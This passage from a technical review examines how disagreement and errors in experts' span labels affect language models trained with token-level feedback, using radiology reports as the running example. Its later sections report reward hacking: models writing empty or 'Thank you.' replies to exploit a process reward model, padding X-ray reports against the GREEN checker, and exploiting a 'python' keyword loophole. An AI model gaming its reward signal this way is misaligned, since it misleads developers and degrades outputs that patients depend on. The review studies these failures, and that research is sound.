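A soft label doesn't record who disagreed. To keep that information, developers can give a model a separate output, or head, for each annotator. Each head learns from one person's labels, and the heads share the rest of the network. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, the average gap between the predicted and actual share of annotators choosing a label was 25 percentage points with majority training, 23 with soft labels and 22 with separate heads. Most of the differences from majority training were too small to be clear.

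*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that ranked systems separately on predicting the share of annotators who chose each label and on predicting each annotator's labels. The top three systems in both rankings predicted individual annotators first and calculated the shares from those predictions. The winner gave a language model examples of each annotator's past labels, which helped far more than knowing the annotator's age or gender.

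Individual annotators' labels are still hard to predict. On a dataset about irony with 506 annotators, the contest's winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always predicting the most common label. No other system did significantly better than that simple rule. On a dataset with only four annotators, the best system cut the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%, but it used the annotators' written explanations of their labels, which can give the label away. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest doesn't show how well these systems would predict a new expert's labels.

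Predicting each expert's labels is useful only if the experts are consistent. When Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators saw 96 comments a second time, they changed their own label about 7% of the time, while two different annotators disagreed on about 23% of comments. Most of the disagreement between annotators was therefore stable enough to learn. Radiologists may be less predictable. If they generally contradict their own earlier reports about as often as a colleague's, as in the small study by Abujudeh and colleagues, a model with a separate head for each radiologist would learn some real differences in standards, but much of its training signal would be chance variation. Before building such a model, a developer could have each expert mark some of the same reports twice, a few weeks apart.

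## What do wrong and missing span labels do to a trained model?

An expert can mislabel a sentence by overlooking an error, applying a personal standard, or accidentally giving the opposite of the label they intended (a random flip). Each kind of mistake affects training differently. Random flips average out as the developer collects more labels, but a model can learn a personal standard as easily as any other pattern, and more labels from the same expert reinforce it.

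### How flips and misses change the average label

Suppose a label of +1 means that a sentence is acceptable and −1 means that it is wrong. If an expert flips a share h of labels at random, the average label of a wrong sentence is

(1 − h) × (−1) + h × (+1) = −(1 − 2h)

and the average label of an acceptable sentence is 1 − 2h. Flipping 10% of labels leaves 80% of the signal, and flipping half of them leaves none. Beyond that, training pushes the model the wrong way.

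These averages can be close to correct even when most of the penalties are wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 sentences with 250 errors, flipping 10% of labels would produce 225 correct flags and 975 false ones. The average label would still be −0.8 for errors and +0.8 for correct sentences, but a model would need to see many similar sentences before the averages outweighed the individual mistakes.

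Experts rarely err so evenly. They tend to miss a large share of errors and falsely flag only a small share of acceptable sentences. If an expert catches a share r of errors and training treats unmarked text as correct, the average label of an error is

r × (−1) + (1 − r) × (+1) = 1 − 2r

The average reward for an error is positive when the expert catches fewer than half of the errors. If unmarked text counts as zero instead, the average is −r, where r is the share of errors the expert catches. This penalty shrinks as r falls but never becomes a reward.

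| Share of errors caught | Average label of an error if unmarked text counts as +1 | If unmarked text counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| 74% | −0.48 | −0.74 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 |
| 30% | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| 17% | +0.66 | −0.17 |

Radiologists who had a correct report for comparison caught at most 74% of planted errors. A catch rate of 17% would explain the MAIRA-X flags if every flag were correct and every error were equally hard to see.

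A positive average label for errors doesn't necessarily lead a model to make more of them, because acceptable text can have a higher average. If the expert flags a share r of errors and a share f of acceptable text, the average label for acceptable text is 1 − 2f, which is 2(r − f) higher than the average for errors. When unmarked text counts as zero, the gap is r − f. Under both schemes, acceptable text has the higher average as long as the expert flags errors more often than acceptable text.

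In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it has just written. Adding the same amount to every label leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one and training can't raise them all at once. This assumes the number of labels is fixed. If every unmarked sentence earns +1, a model can also increase its total reward by writing more sentences.

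The sign of the average weight matters more when a developer trains repeatedly on a fixed set of answers. Suppose a model names the wrong vein 10% of the time, and the developer retrains it on a set of its answers, weighting each by its label. With a catch rate of 17% and a false-flag rate of 1%, the average weight is 0.66 for wrong answers and 0.98 for right ones. Training would only reduce the share of wrong answers from 10% to about 7%. With a catch rate above 50%, the average weight for wrong answers would be negative, and training would push their share toward zero.

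Wang and colleagues similarly argue for putting precision first. Their TEXT2GRAD method gives unmarked text a reward of zero, so a missed token only makes updates sparser, while a reward with the wrong sign corrupts the update. Their reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as bad in answers to general questions, but training on its marks still gave better results than training on a single score per answer.

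They also tried labelling about 70% of tokens in a summarization task instead of about 30%, and the summaries got worse. Their overlap with human-written summaries fell from 0.291 to 0.196 on a standard measure. The extra labels fell mostly on function words such as "the" and "of", so the result is stronger evidence of harm from poor labels than from having more of them.

### Misses and false flags together

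Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how both kinds of mistake affect GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, an automatic checker accepts or rejects each one, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The checker's quality depends on J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For an expert who flags errors, J is r − f.

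In their simplified model, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If it is negative, they take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs, the direction of learning reversed at J = 0, as predicted. An expert who catches 17% of errors and falsely flags 1% of acceptable text has a J of 0.16, which is enough for slow progress.

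In theory, noise with a positive J changes only the speed of learning, but real training runs end before the model catches up with one trained without noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists scores from the Python experiments at J = 0.3. The model scored 20.8 without noise, 16.0 when the checker's mistakes were mostly rejecting correct programs, and 14.6 when they were mostly accepting wrong ones. Missed errors therefore seem to lower the score slightly more than false flags do when the checker gives accepted answers full reward.

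A single J for all errors can also hide differences between them. If experts never notice a particular error but occasionally flag the acceptable alternative, J is slightly negative for that error. Training would then slowly make that error more likely, even if the same experts catch most other errors.

### Is noisy data destructive or good enough?

Researchers have mostly tested the effects of wrong labels in mathematics and programming, where they can get reliable labels for comparison. The labels in these tests usually judge whole answers instead of spans, and the results seem to conflict.

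Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the supposedly wrong answers used in some earlier work were right. That work had suggested that label quality hardly matters, because a model trained entirely on those answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and in other cases the software didn't recognise the same answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang removed the 16.4% of examples with these flaws, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers, and used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

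The model trained only on wrong answers scored 9.0 percentage points lower on a standard set of 500 problems than one trained on correct answers. On two sets of competition problems, the gaps were 8.5 and 10.0 points. The model trained on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. The gap grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified algorithms with half the answers wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data, including one designed to correct for noise that had the true noise rate.

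The same model had produced these wrong answers before training. It already tended to give them, so it earned an average reward 149% higher on them than on the correct answers. Span labels could have a similar effect if experts overlook plausible mistakes that a model often makes, because training would then reinforce those mistakes.

Zhu and Kang also tested human annotators' mistakes in BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They checked 600 training examples and corrected 372 (62%), then trained five models on each version. On a separately corrected test set, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. This is the closest of these experiments to training on flawed expert labels, but the reward still depended only on the final result, not on individual steps. Whether a loss of up to 12 points is "destructive"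 when 62% of the examples were wrong depends partly on how large a loss one expected.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training tolerated more noise. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results. With 20% reversed, the score was within one point of the score without noise, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger. With 30% reversed, the score was about two points below the noise-free score, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

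Those figures come from reversing the results for every answer to a question at once. Reversing results for individual answers did more harm. At 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.864 when they reversed results individually and 0.891 when they reversed them for all of a question's answers together, compared with 0.900 without noise. They ran the individual version only twice, but the mathematics of GRPO gives a reason to expect a difference.

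Suppose a model writes eight correct answers to a question. If the checker wrongly rejects all eight, they get the same score, so GRPO makes no update. If it wrongly rejects only one, that answer's score is 2.65 standard deviations below the group's average and the other seven are 0.38 above it, so training penalises a correct answer. When the answers differ in quality and the checker reverses all the group's scores with probability p, each reversal flips the sign of every relative score, so the expected update is multiplied by 1 − 2p.

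Experts' mistakes look more like individual reversals, since a radiologist who misses an error in one report doesn't reverse their verdict on every other report about the same scan. Plesner and colleagues also drew new random mistakes each time the model returned to a problem, so the mistakes could cancel out, but a fixed set of expert marks contains the same mistakes on every pass.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, and these wrong labels stayed the same. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models did nearly as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. With 50% or more wrong, Meta's Llama models got worse in those subjects, and Qwen models got worse on graph puzzles. Some of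 this tolerance may not be real, because supposedly wrong answers can turn out to be right, as Zhu and Kang found.

Llama's reward during mathematics training was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the answers. A small Llama model tolerated 70% wrong labels much better after further training on mathematical text and worked solutions. Other work in Gupta and Joshi's survey also found that tolerance depends on the model. One Qwen model scored 72.0% after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. At 30%, J is 0.4, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts only slower learning, not collapse. Developers therefore can't assume that a noise level safe for one model or subject is safe for another.

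Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the mistakes matters more than how often they occur. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker wrongly accepted such answers only half the time, the model didn't learn to use the word.

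Experts could create a similar loophole if they consistently overlook one type of error. If they often overlook omissions, for example, a model could avoid penalties by leaving out anything uncertain. A developer who measured only the overall share of missed errors would not anticipate this problem.

### Wrong labels on individual steps

The step labels used to train process reward models are closer to span labels. Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that about 20% of the human step labels in PRM800K, the dataset from Lightman and colleagues, are wrong. Many newer datasets use automatic labels. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step is labeled correct if at least one continuation reaches the right final answer. This method can label a wrong step correct if the model later fixes the mistake, or a correct step wrong if no continuation reaches the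 right answer.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) labelled about a million steps this way, with eight continuations per step, and trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on them. On school mathematics problems, the model accepted 92.7% of correct solutions but identified the error in only 33.2% of faulty ones. A model would learn this leniency from labels that mark many wrong steps as correct.

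They then improved the labels in two stages. First, they used another language model to find continuations that had reached the right answer only by correcting the step in question, and they stopped counting these as successes. Next, they retrained the process reward model several times, replacing a step's label with the model's score whenever the two differed by more than a set amount.

| Training labels | F1 for judging solutions (average of four test sets) | Accuracy when picking the best of eight solutions |
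|---|---|---|
| Original automatic labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After discounting later corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After the model also revised labels | 57.4 | 75.9% |

F1 here combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones. One solution contained a step stating that 481, which is 13 × 37, is prime. The first model scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model scored it 35.8.

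The benefit for choosing answers was much smaller. Picking the most common of the eight answers was right 75.8% of the time, almost the same rate as picking with the final process reward model. Xie and colleagues did not test whether reinforcement learning with their cleaner labels improves a model.

Letting a model revise its training labels would be riskier when the labels come from experts. The procedure assumes that a label is probably wrong if the model's prediction differs strongly from it. If a radiologist catches an error that the model can't recognise, the procedure will weaken a correct label. Dawid and Skene's method has a similar weakness when one expert notices errors that colleagues overlook.

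Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied 3.17 million automatic labels on steps in problems that involve images. A step was labeled positive if at least one of 16 continuations from it reached the right answer, so a step that succeeded once got the same label as one that succeeded every time. Li and colleagues argue that the positive labels with the fewest successes behind them act like flipped labels.

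If q is the probability that a step is correct, flipping labels at rate η changes the probability of a positive label to (1 − 2η)q + η. This is the same shrinkage as with labels of +1 and −1. They also calculate the average squared size of a training update at the ideal model, which is proportional to

(1 − 4η) · q(1 − q) + η

For a step that is correct with 95% probability, flipping 10% of labels raises the total from 0.048 to 0.129, most of which is then noise. Li and colleagues treat the first term as the useful signal, and it reaches zero when 25% of labels are flipped. Learning can continue past that point, because the labels still favor the correct answer on average until half of them are flipped.

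They used this analysis to select training data. Their score is higher for solutions that contain both correct and incorrect steps and whose positive labels are based on many successful continuations. The table shows F1 on human-labelled steps for one of the two models they trained.

| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 565,096 solutions | 65.1 |
| Random 25% | 63.4 |
| The 25% with the most reliable positive labels | 62.8 |
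| The 25% with the highest combined score | 65.5 |
| Random 10% | 62.9 |
| The 10% with the highest combined score | 65.5 |

This model needed only a tenth of the data to match the full set, while the other model needed a quarter. Choosing for reliability alone did slightly worse than choosing at random, though the differences are small. The most reliable solutions probably contain few errors, so they give the model little practice in telling good steps from bad. A developer who kept only the reports that every radiologist accepted would have the same problem. It would be better to keep reports that contain both confirmed errors and text that experts have checked and accepted.

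### How disputed spans can still improve a model

CH-Wang and colleagues found that marking spans can be useful even when annotators hardly ever mark the same ones. They had Llama-3.1-8B write pairs of answers to demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Four annotators marked phrases they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as a factual error or too many words, and then chose the better answer of each pair. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked phrases and 0.5 liked ones per answer. The whole task took only 9% longer than choosing the better answer without marking phrases.

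All four annotated the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on the exact spans and reasons.

Llama then revised its own answers, fixing one disliked phrase at a time from start to finish. Pairing each version with the one before it gave 1,303 preference pairs from 277 answers. CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on these pairs and compared it with a Llama model trained on the annotators' choices between the two original answers. They rated the models by Elo, which turns wins in head-to-head comparisons into scores.

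| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Choices between two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and final version | 1612 | 1617 |
| Every step of the revision | 1634 | 1629 |

The human-judged lead of 169 points over training on choices means winning about 73% of comparisons. But people made only 263 comparisons across all the models, on 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of 51% to 81%. The AI judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts and gave a clearer lead of 207 to 291 points. The last two rows differ too little to show that the intermediate steps helped.

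The design explains why low agreement did so little harm. Annotators didn't have to mark everything they disliked. If an answer has 20 weaknesses that all of them would acknowledge, and each annotator marks five at random, two annotators would share only 1.25 marks on average, although none of the marks would be wrong. Unmarked text also appears in both versions of a preference pair, so training doesn't reward a weakness that annotators missed. The effect is close to counting unmarked text as zero.

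Each chain of edits followed one annotator's marks, so the model never received opposite requests from two people about the same answer. The full dataset still mixed the preferences of four people.

The rewriting step also made exact boundaries less important, because Llama could edit beyond the marked phrase and received the annotator's reasons. If one annotator marked a single word and another marked the whole sentence, both marks could lead to the same revision.

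But the rewriting makes it hard to tell how much the human marks contributed. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test revisions made without human feedback or with randomly placed marks, so some of the gain may come from letting a model revise its own work. The larger number of pairs was not the main reason for the gain, because a sample of the step-by-step pairs as small as the other datasets still reached 1620. Unlike the model trained on choices, the models trained on edits had first learned to imitate the final revised answers. That preparation alone did not help, leaving the human rating at 1377.

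The method also suits these questions better than it would suit radiology. Many of the complaints were about style or lack of detail, and Llama could reread the source document to fix a disliked phrase. But if a radiologist marks the position of a catheter tip as wrong without correcting it, the model has to find the right position on an X-ray it has already misread.

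## Does token-level feedback inherit expert disagreement or amplify it?

Token-level feedback inherits the disagreement in the experts' labels. Whether training amplifies it depends mostly on how far each label's effect spreads beyond its own tokens and how hard the developer trains the model against an imperfect error marker. If labels affect only the tokens they cover, they can add less noise than one verdict on the whole text.

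### Do the same people agree less about spans than about whole texts?

Three studies had the same people judge whole texts and also make finer judgements. The MAIRA-X figures are the rough estimates from earlier sections.

| Study | Whole-text judgement | Agreement | Finer judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Which of two answers is better | kappa 0.47 | Exact phrases and reasons | "negligible" |
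| MetricEval-BodyCT | Ranking of three versions of a CT report | tau-b 0.65 | Number of errors | tau-b 0.69 |
| | | | Number of significant errors | tau-b 0.40 |
| MAIRA-X | Score for the report | correlation 0.16 | Which sentences are wrong | kappa 0.28 |

Only the first study shows a sharp drop in agreement. In the CT dataset from Corbière and colleagues, radiologists agreed about as well on the number of errors as on which version was most faithful to the original report. Agreement varied more by type of error, from 0.82 for wrong measurements to 0.42 for wrong comparisons with earlier scans. These figures measure agreement on the number of errors, not their location.

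The sharp drop in agreement in the first study is suggestive, but the two judgements had different rules. CH-Wang and colleagues made every annotator choose one of two answers but didn't ask anyone to mark every flaw, and they counted marks with slightly different boundaries as disagreement.

A verdict also averages over many small judgements. Suppose one answer has ten errors and another has four, and two annotators each have an independent 50% chance of noticing any given error. Each will mark only about half of the errors the other marks, because they miss the rest, not because they dispute them. They will still agree on which answer has more errors 89% of the time, if each tosses a coin after counting the same number in both answers.

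Agreement on a text's overall score can also hide disagreement about its errors. Two radiologists may give a report the same low score, one because of what it says about the catheter and the other because of what it says about the lungs. So some of the disagreement that appears when experts mark spans was already there.

### How much noise reaches the model?

In reinforcement learning, each token gets an amount of credit, and training changes the model by

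Σ_t A_t · s_t

where A_t is the credit for token t and s_t is the gradient of the log-probability of that token. If the credit is wrong by e_t, the mistake adds Σ_t e_t · s_t to the update.

The model samples each token from its own probabilities, so the gradient s_t averages to zero given the preceding text, and the gradients for different tokens are uncorrelated. If the mistakes e_t don't depend on what the model wrote, the cross terms cancel, and the expected squared size of the noise is G · Σ_t E[e_t²], where G is the average squared size of s_t.

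Suppose each label has an independent mistake with mean zero and variance σ². If each token's credit also includes all later labels, the credit for token t includes T − t + 1 mistakes, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Over the whole text, the total is T + (T − 1) + … + 1 = T(T + 1)/2.

| How the developer assigns credit | Noise, in units of Gσ² | For 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, applied to every token | T | 100 |
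| A label for each token, applied only to that token | T | 100 |
| The same, but only 20 tokens have noisy labels | 20 | 20 |
| Each token's label plus all later labels | T(T + 1)/2 | 5,050 |
| All token labels added into one verdict | T² | 10,000 |

Summing later labels therefore gives about 50 times as much squared noise as using one verdict, so the noise is typically about seven times as large. This assumes that a verdict on the whole text is no noisier than a label on a single token. If the developer instead gets the verdict by adding up the same token labels, using the verdict is noisier than summing later labels, with squared noise of 10,000.

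Most methods also discount later rewards. In the full TEXT2GRAD method from Wang and colleagues, a token's credit includes later rewards, each multiplied by about 0.95 for every token of distance, which would reduce the 5,050 to about 930. Wang and colleagues calculate that a reward 20 tokens before the end gets about 2.8 times the weight it would have if the model received it only at the end. They describe this as nearly three times more effective for early tokens, but a wrong mark in the same place also gets 2.8 times the weight.

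Token-level errors in real marks are not independent, because one false mark usually covers several tokens. Suppose an expert wrongly marks the final token of a 100-token answer, and that token gets a reward of −1. With undiscounted summing, all 100 tokens get a credit of −1, and the squared noise is 100G. If the false mark covers the last 20 tokens and each gets a reward of −1, the first 80 tokens each get a credit of −20, and the squared noise is 34,870G. Splitting a single −1 evenly over the 20 tokens reduces it to 87G. Without summing, the mark would affect only the 20 tokens it covers.

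Developers have a reason to sum later rewards, though, because an early phrase can cause a later mistake. If a model begins a report by writing that a catheter has moved, it may then invent a new position for the catheter. If credit stays on the marked tokens, the opening phrase isn't penalized, and neither is an omission unless the developer attaches it to some part of the text.

### The gain from knowing where the error is

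A verdict on the whole text also blames good sentences for bad ones, so noise is only part of the comparison. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes this problem in the usual setup, where one final reward influences the credit of every token. The credits often have the same sign, so they do little to separate good choices from bad ones.

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and an expert catches 60% of errors and falsely flags 1% of acceptable sentences. If the developer applies the expert's total number of flags to every sentence, distinguishing wrong sentences from right ones takes about 3.7 times as many answers as it would if each flag affected only its own sentence. The advantage of sentence-level flags is smaller when errors are rare. If only 2.5% of sentences are wrong, the ratio is 1.9, and a perfectly accurate count of errors in the whole answer would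 be more useful than this expert's sentence flags.

*ProcessLight* (2026) measured how often a verdict assigns blame to the wrong step. The researchers had a small language model reason about 100 traffic situations, then reversed some true statements in its reasoning and replaced some final decisions with worse ones. Training on the outcome alone would have pushed 22% of the reasoning steps in the wrong direction, and adding labels for individual steps reduced that to zero. Because the researchers planted the mistakes and another language model supplied the correct labels, the result is closer to a measure of the possible gain from step labels than a test of expert labels.

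Location matters more in longer answers. In *The Critical Horizon* (2026), Emadi proves that, under certain assumptions, the information a final outcome carries about an earlier step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in between. In one example, a factory tests 10,000 finished wafers. If each stage preserves at most 85% of the signal about earlier stages, the final test can reveal problems up to about 47 stages back, or 72 if the limit is 90%. Generating many answers from the same starting point helps only a little, because their outcomes are correlated.

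Emadi assumes that the step labels are correct. If experts make random mistakes at a constant rate, the number of labels a developer needs rises by a fixed factor that doesn't grow with the distance to the end of the answer. For long texts, noisy labels in the right place can therefore be more useful than an accurate final verdict. This argument doesn't cover mistakes that experts make consistently.

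### Experiments with different units

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating the effect of the unit of text being scored. They trained reward models that scored different units on the same set of about 700,000 preferences between whole answers, then used each reward model to train a language model. Their "segments" are short phrases that start wherever the next token is hard for the model to predict. The table shows the language models' win rates against an older GPT-4 model on 500 difficult requests.

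| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini | Phi3.1-mini | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.1% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Whole answer | 31.3% | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| Text between punctuation marks | 32.8% | not given | not given |
| Segment | 34.0% | 28.5% | 30.4% |
| Token | 27.2% | 23.2% | 26.0% |

Scoring segments worked best with all three models. Scoring tokens worked better than scoring whole answers with two models and worse with the third, so a finer unit isn't always an improvement. Yin and colleagues argue that a token is often a fragment of a word and means little by itself. In another test, they used a reward model trained on whole answers to score segments, and Phi3-mini's win rate fell to 11.1%, far below its starting point. Using a reward model to score smaller units than it was trained on can therefore make the language model worse.

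In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) used error spans marked by professional translators on about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations. Their method lowers the probability of the marked spans. They compared it with methods that used the same marks only to decide whether a whole translation was good or which of two was better. The span method was significantly better than every alternative for English–German and always in the top group for Chinese–English.

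This is the best evidence here that imperfect expert marks are more useful when their locations are kept. However, software judged the results, and one of the two scoring programs was trained on the same years of translators' marks, so it may favour a model that has picked up those translators' habits. The other program was not trained on those marks.

In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) also got better translations and steadier training from token rewards than from sentence scores. An automatic system, xCOMET, marked the errors, so the same standard applied to every text.

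Finer feedback did worse in a study of AI-generated images. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, trained some reward models on people's overall ratings of about 5,000 images. Other models first predicted separate qualities, such as whether an image was distorted or matched the verbs in the prompt. The models trained directly on overall ratings predicted people's preferences better, even with the same number of images, and the gap was larger for a fixed annotation budget. Finer feedback helped in an artificial task where the researchers knew which qualities mattered. In the image study, another AI model supplied the detailed ratings, which described the whole image instead of marking locations.

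Other researchers have varied the label noise while keeping the labelled unit fixed. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a method that learns from labels on whole solutions how to score individual steps. The researchers replaced 5% to 20% of the correct solutions with faulty ones that they still labelled correct, and performance tended to fall as they replaced more.

None of these experiments tests real expert disagreement at different levels of detail. Wu and colleagues (2023), who introduced rewards for separate categories of error, carefully controlled annotation quality and left noisier feedback to later research. A direct test would give the same texts to several experts, train one model on each expert's span labels and another on the same expert's verdicts, and compare how much the models differ.

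### Why personal standards don't average out

Suppose E experts provide N labels of the same kind of text. The squared error in the average label is roughly

τ²/E + σ²/N

where τ² is the variance between the experts' standards and σ² is the variance of their random mistakes. More labels from the same expert reduce only the second term. To reduce the first, the developer has to hire more experts.

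Training can also turn a small difference between experts into a large difference in the model's behaviour. Suppose a model is equally likely to list every harmless cyst or to summarise them in a sentence. Of the experts, 55% accept only the list and 45% only the summary. With rewards of +1 and −1, the list earns an average of 0.1 and the summary −0.1. The usual training objective includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model, and its best solution multiplies the odds of the list by exp(0.2/β). The model would write the list 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.05.

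If each verdict on a whole text is the sum of its sentence labels, training on the verdicts leads to the same final preference as training on the labels. Whole-text feedback can therefore also produce this kind of amplification. But the model learns the preference faster from precise labels, which is a disadvantage when the preference is only one expert's habit.

Random mistakes can do lasting harm too, if the developer uses the labels to train a reward model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes experiments with simulated annotators who compared whole answers. Further optimization kept improving the language model when the comparisons had no added mistakes, but eventually stopped helping when the researchers added random ones. This is probably because a reward model trained on a limited number of labels learns some of the random mistakes, which then become fixed flaws that the language model can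 exploit.

### Exploiting a learned error marker

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, then used it to train a language model on mathematics. When each step's credit included the rewards for all later steps, training collapsed by the 25th update. By the 80th update, the average score on five tests had dropped from 39.5 to about 30.

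The reward model gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that carried it out, and summing the scores widened the gap. This bias, rather than random noise, was the main problem, and the language model learned to plan without solving anything. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that a few steps with high rewards can make up for a wrong one. In Emadi's example, each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be correct. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that the whole solution is correct is only 37%.

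Cheng and colleagues instead based the credit on the lowest-scoring step. Training became stable, and the average score rose to about 49, compared with about 48 after training on checked final answers. It also took about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. After about 270 updates, however, the model began to exploit the reward model by writing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it scored each step without information about whether anything followed. Training remained stable when the researchers also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

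Using the lowest score may be a poor choice for expert labels, because one false flag can then determine the whole answer's credit. If an expert falsely flags 1% of acceptable sentences, 18% of error-free 20-sentence reports will contain at least one false flag.

In radiology, the clearest example of exploitation comes from *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had CheXagent, a model that writes chest X-ray reports, produce four reports for each of 80,000 training examples. GREEN, a language model that checks a report for errors against a radiologist's version, scored all four. The researchers then trained CheXagent to prefer the highest-scoring report over the lowest-scoring one.

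The preferred reports were only 6.9% longer on average, but training with the settings that gave the highest GREEN scores lengthened the average report from 55.8 words to 140.2. Most of the added text was repetition. The radiologists' own reports averaged 58.4 words.

Hein and colleagues used GREEN to choose both the training examples and the settings, so it affected this result twice. They then chose the settings again using a version of GREEN that divides the score by the report's relative length when the report is longer than the radiologist's. With the same training examples, the average length fell to 68.7 words. Reports from a newer model, CheXagent-2, grew by only 30% with ordinary GREEN, even though the preferred reports in its training data were 19.3% longer than the rejected ones. Its original reports were shorter than the radiologists', so some of that growth was probably useful.

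They also tried a general measure of text similarity instead of GREEN. On a separate test of whether reports mentioned the right findings, the similarity measure improved CheXagent's average score by 12.2%, compared with 7.4% for GREEN. With CheXagent-2, GREEN did better. A measure designed to find clinical errors is therefore not always the better training signal, possibly because a model can exploit it more.

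GREEN gave each report a single score, so this example shows the danger of training against a learned error marker, not of token-level feedback specifically. However, rewarding every unmarked sentence would also encourage padding.

Corbière and colleagues' RadMatch counts only errors, so padding a report doesn't improve its score. But a model trained to lower that count might start by writing something close to a fixed template for every patient. Corbière and colleagues compared AI-written CT reports with a template that describes only normal findings and ignores the scan. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the AI model made significantly more serious errors than the template.

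### Choices that limit amplification

When experts agree on which sentence contains an error but not on the exact words, labeling the whole sentence avoids teaching the model a disputed boundary. If later rewards count toward earlier tokens, long marked spans can count for more just because they are long. To prevent this, the developer can give the sentence one reward or divide it among the tokens, as Yin and colleagues did with segments.

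Where the boundaries are reliable, penalizing the span as a whole is still better than penalizing every token separately. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a translation that wrongly says "disguise", which the model writes as "dis" and "guise". Once the model has written "dis", "guise" is the natural way to finish the word. Their loss for a marked span is

−|w| · log(1 − p_span)

where w is the severity weight and p_span is the probability of the whole span. Suppose the model gives "dis" a probability of 50% and "guise" 99%. Penalizing the tokens separately pushes down on "guise" about twice as hard as on "dis". The span loss pushes down on "dis" 50 times as hard as on "guise", so most of the correction falls where the model made the wrong choice.

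Radiologists sometimes contradict each other in the replacement text they write, but experts may only need to mark the errors. In *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), translation models improved about as much from error marks as from full corrections, and marking took far less effort. This may not hold for X-rays that the model has misread.

The usual severity weights for translation count a major error five times as much as a minor one, so a false major mark adds 25 times as much squared noise as a false minor one. If half of the experts call an error major and half call it minor, their weights have a variance of 4. Weights of 2 and 1 would reduce the variance to 0.25, but the model would learn less about which errors are dangerous. Large weights make sense only for severity distinctions that experts can make consistently, such as whether a catheter needs to be moved.

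The weights also interact with span length. Ramos and colleagues give every word in a marked span the same weight. With the usual weights of 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, a minor error marked across a 20-word sentence would have a total penalty of 20, compared with 5 for a one-word major error such as "left" instead of "right". They used a different scale because the usual one worked less well for training.

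In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), three professional translators clicked on wrong words, with instructions to mark as little as possible, and the researchers assumed that every other word was acceptable. That assumption is reasonable for short sentences that a translator has read in full, but riskier for long reports in which experts miss many errors.

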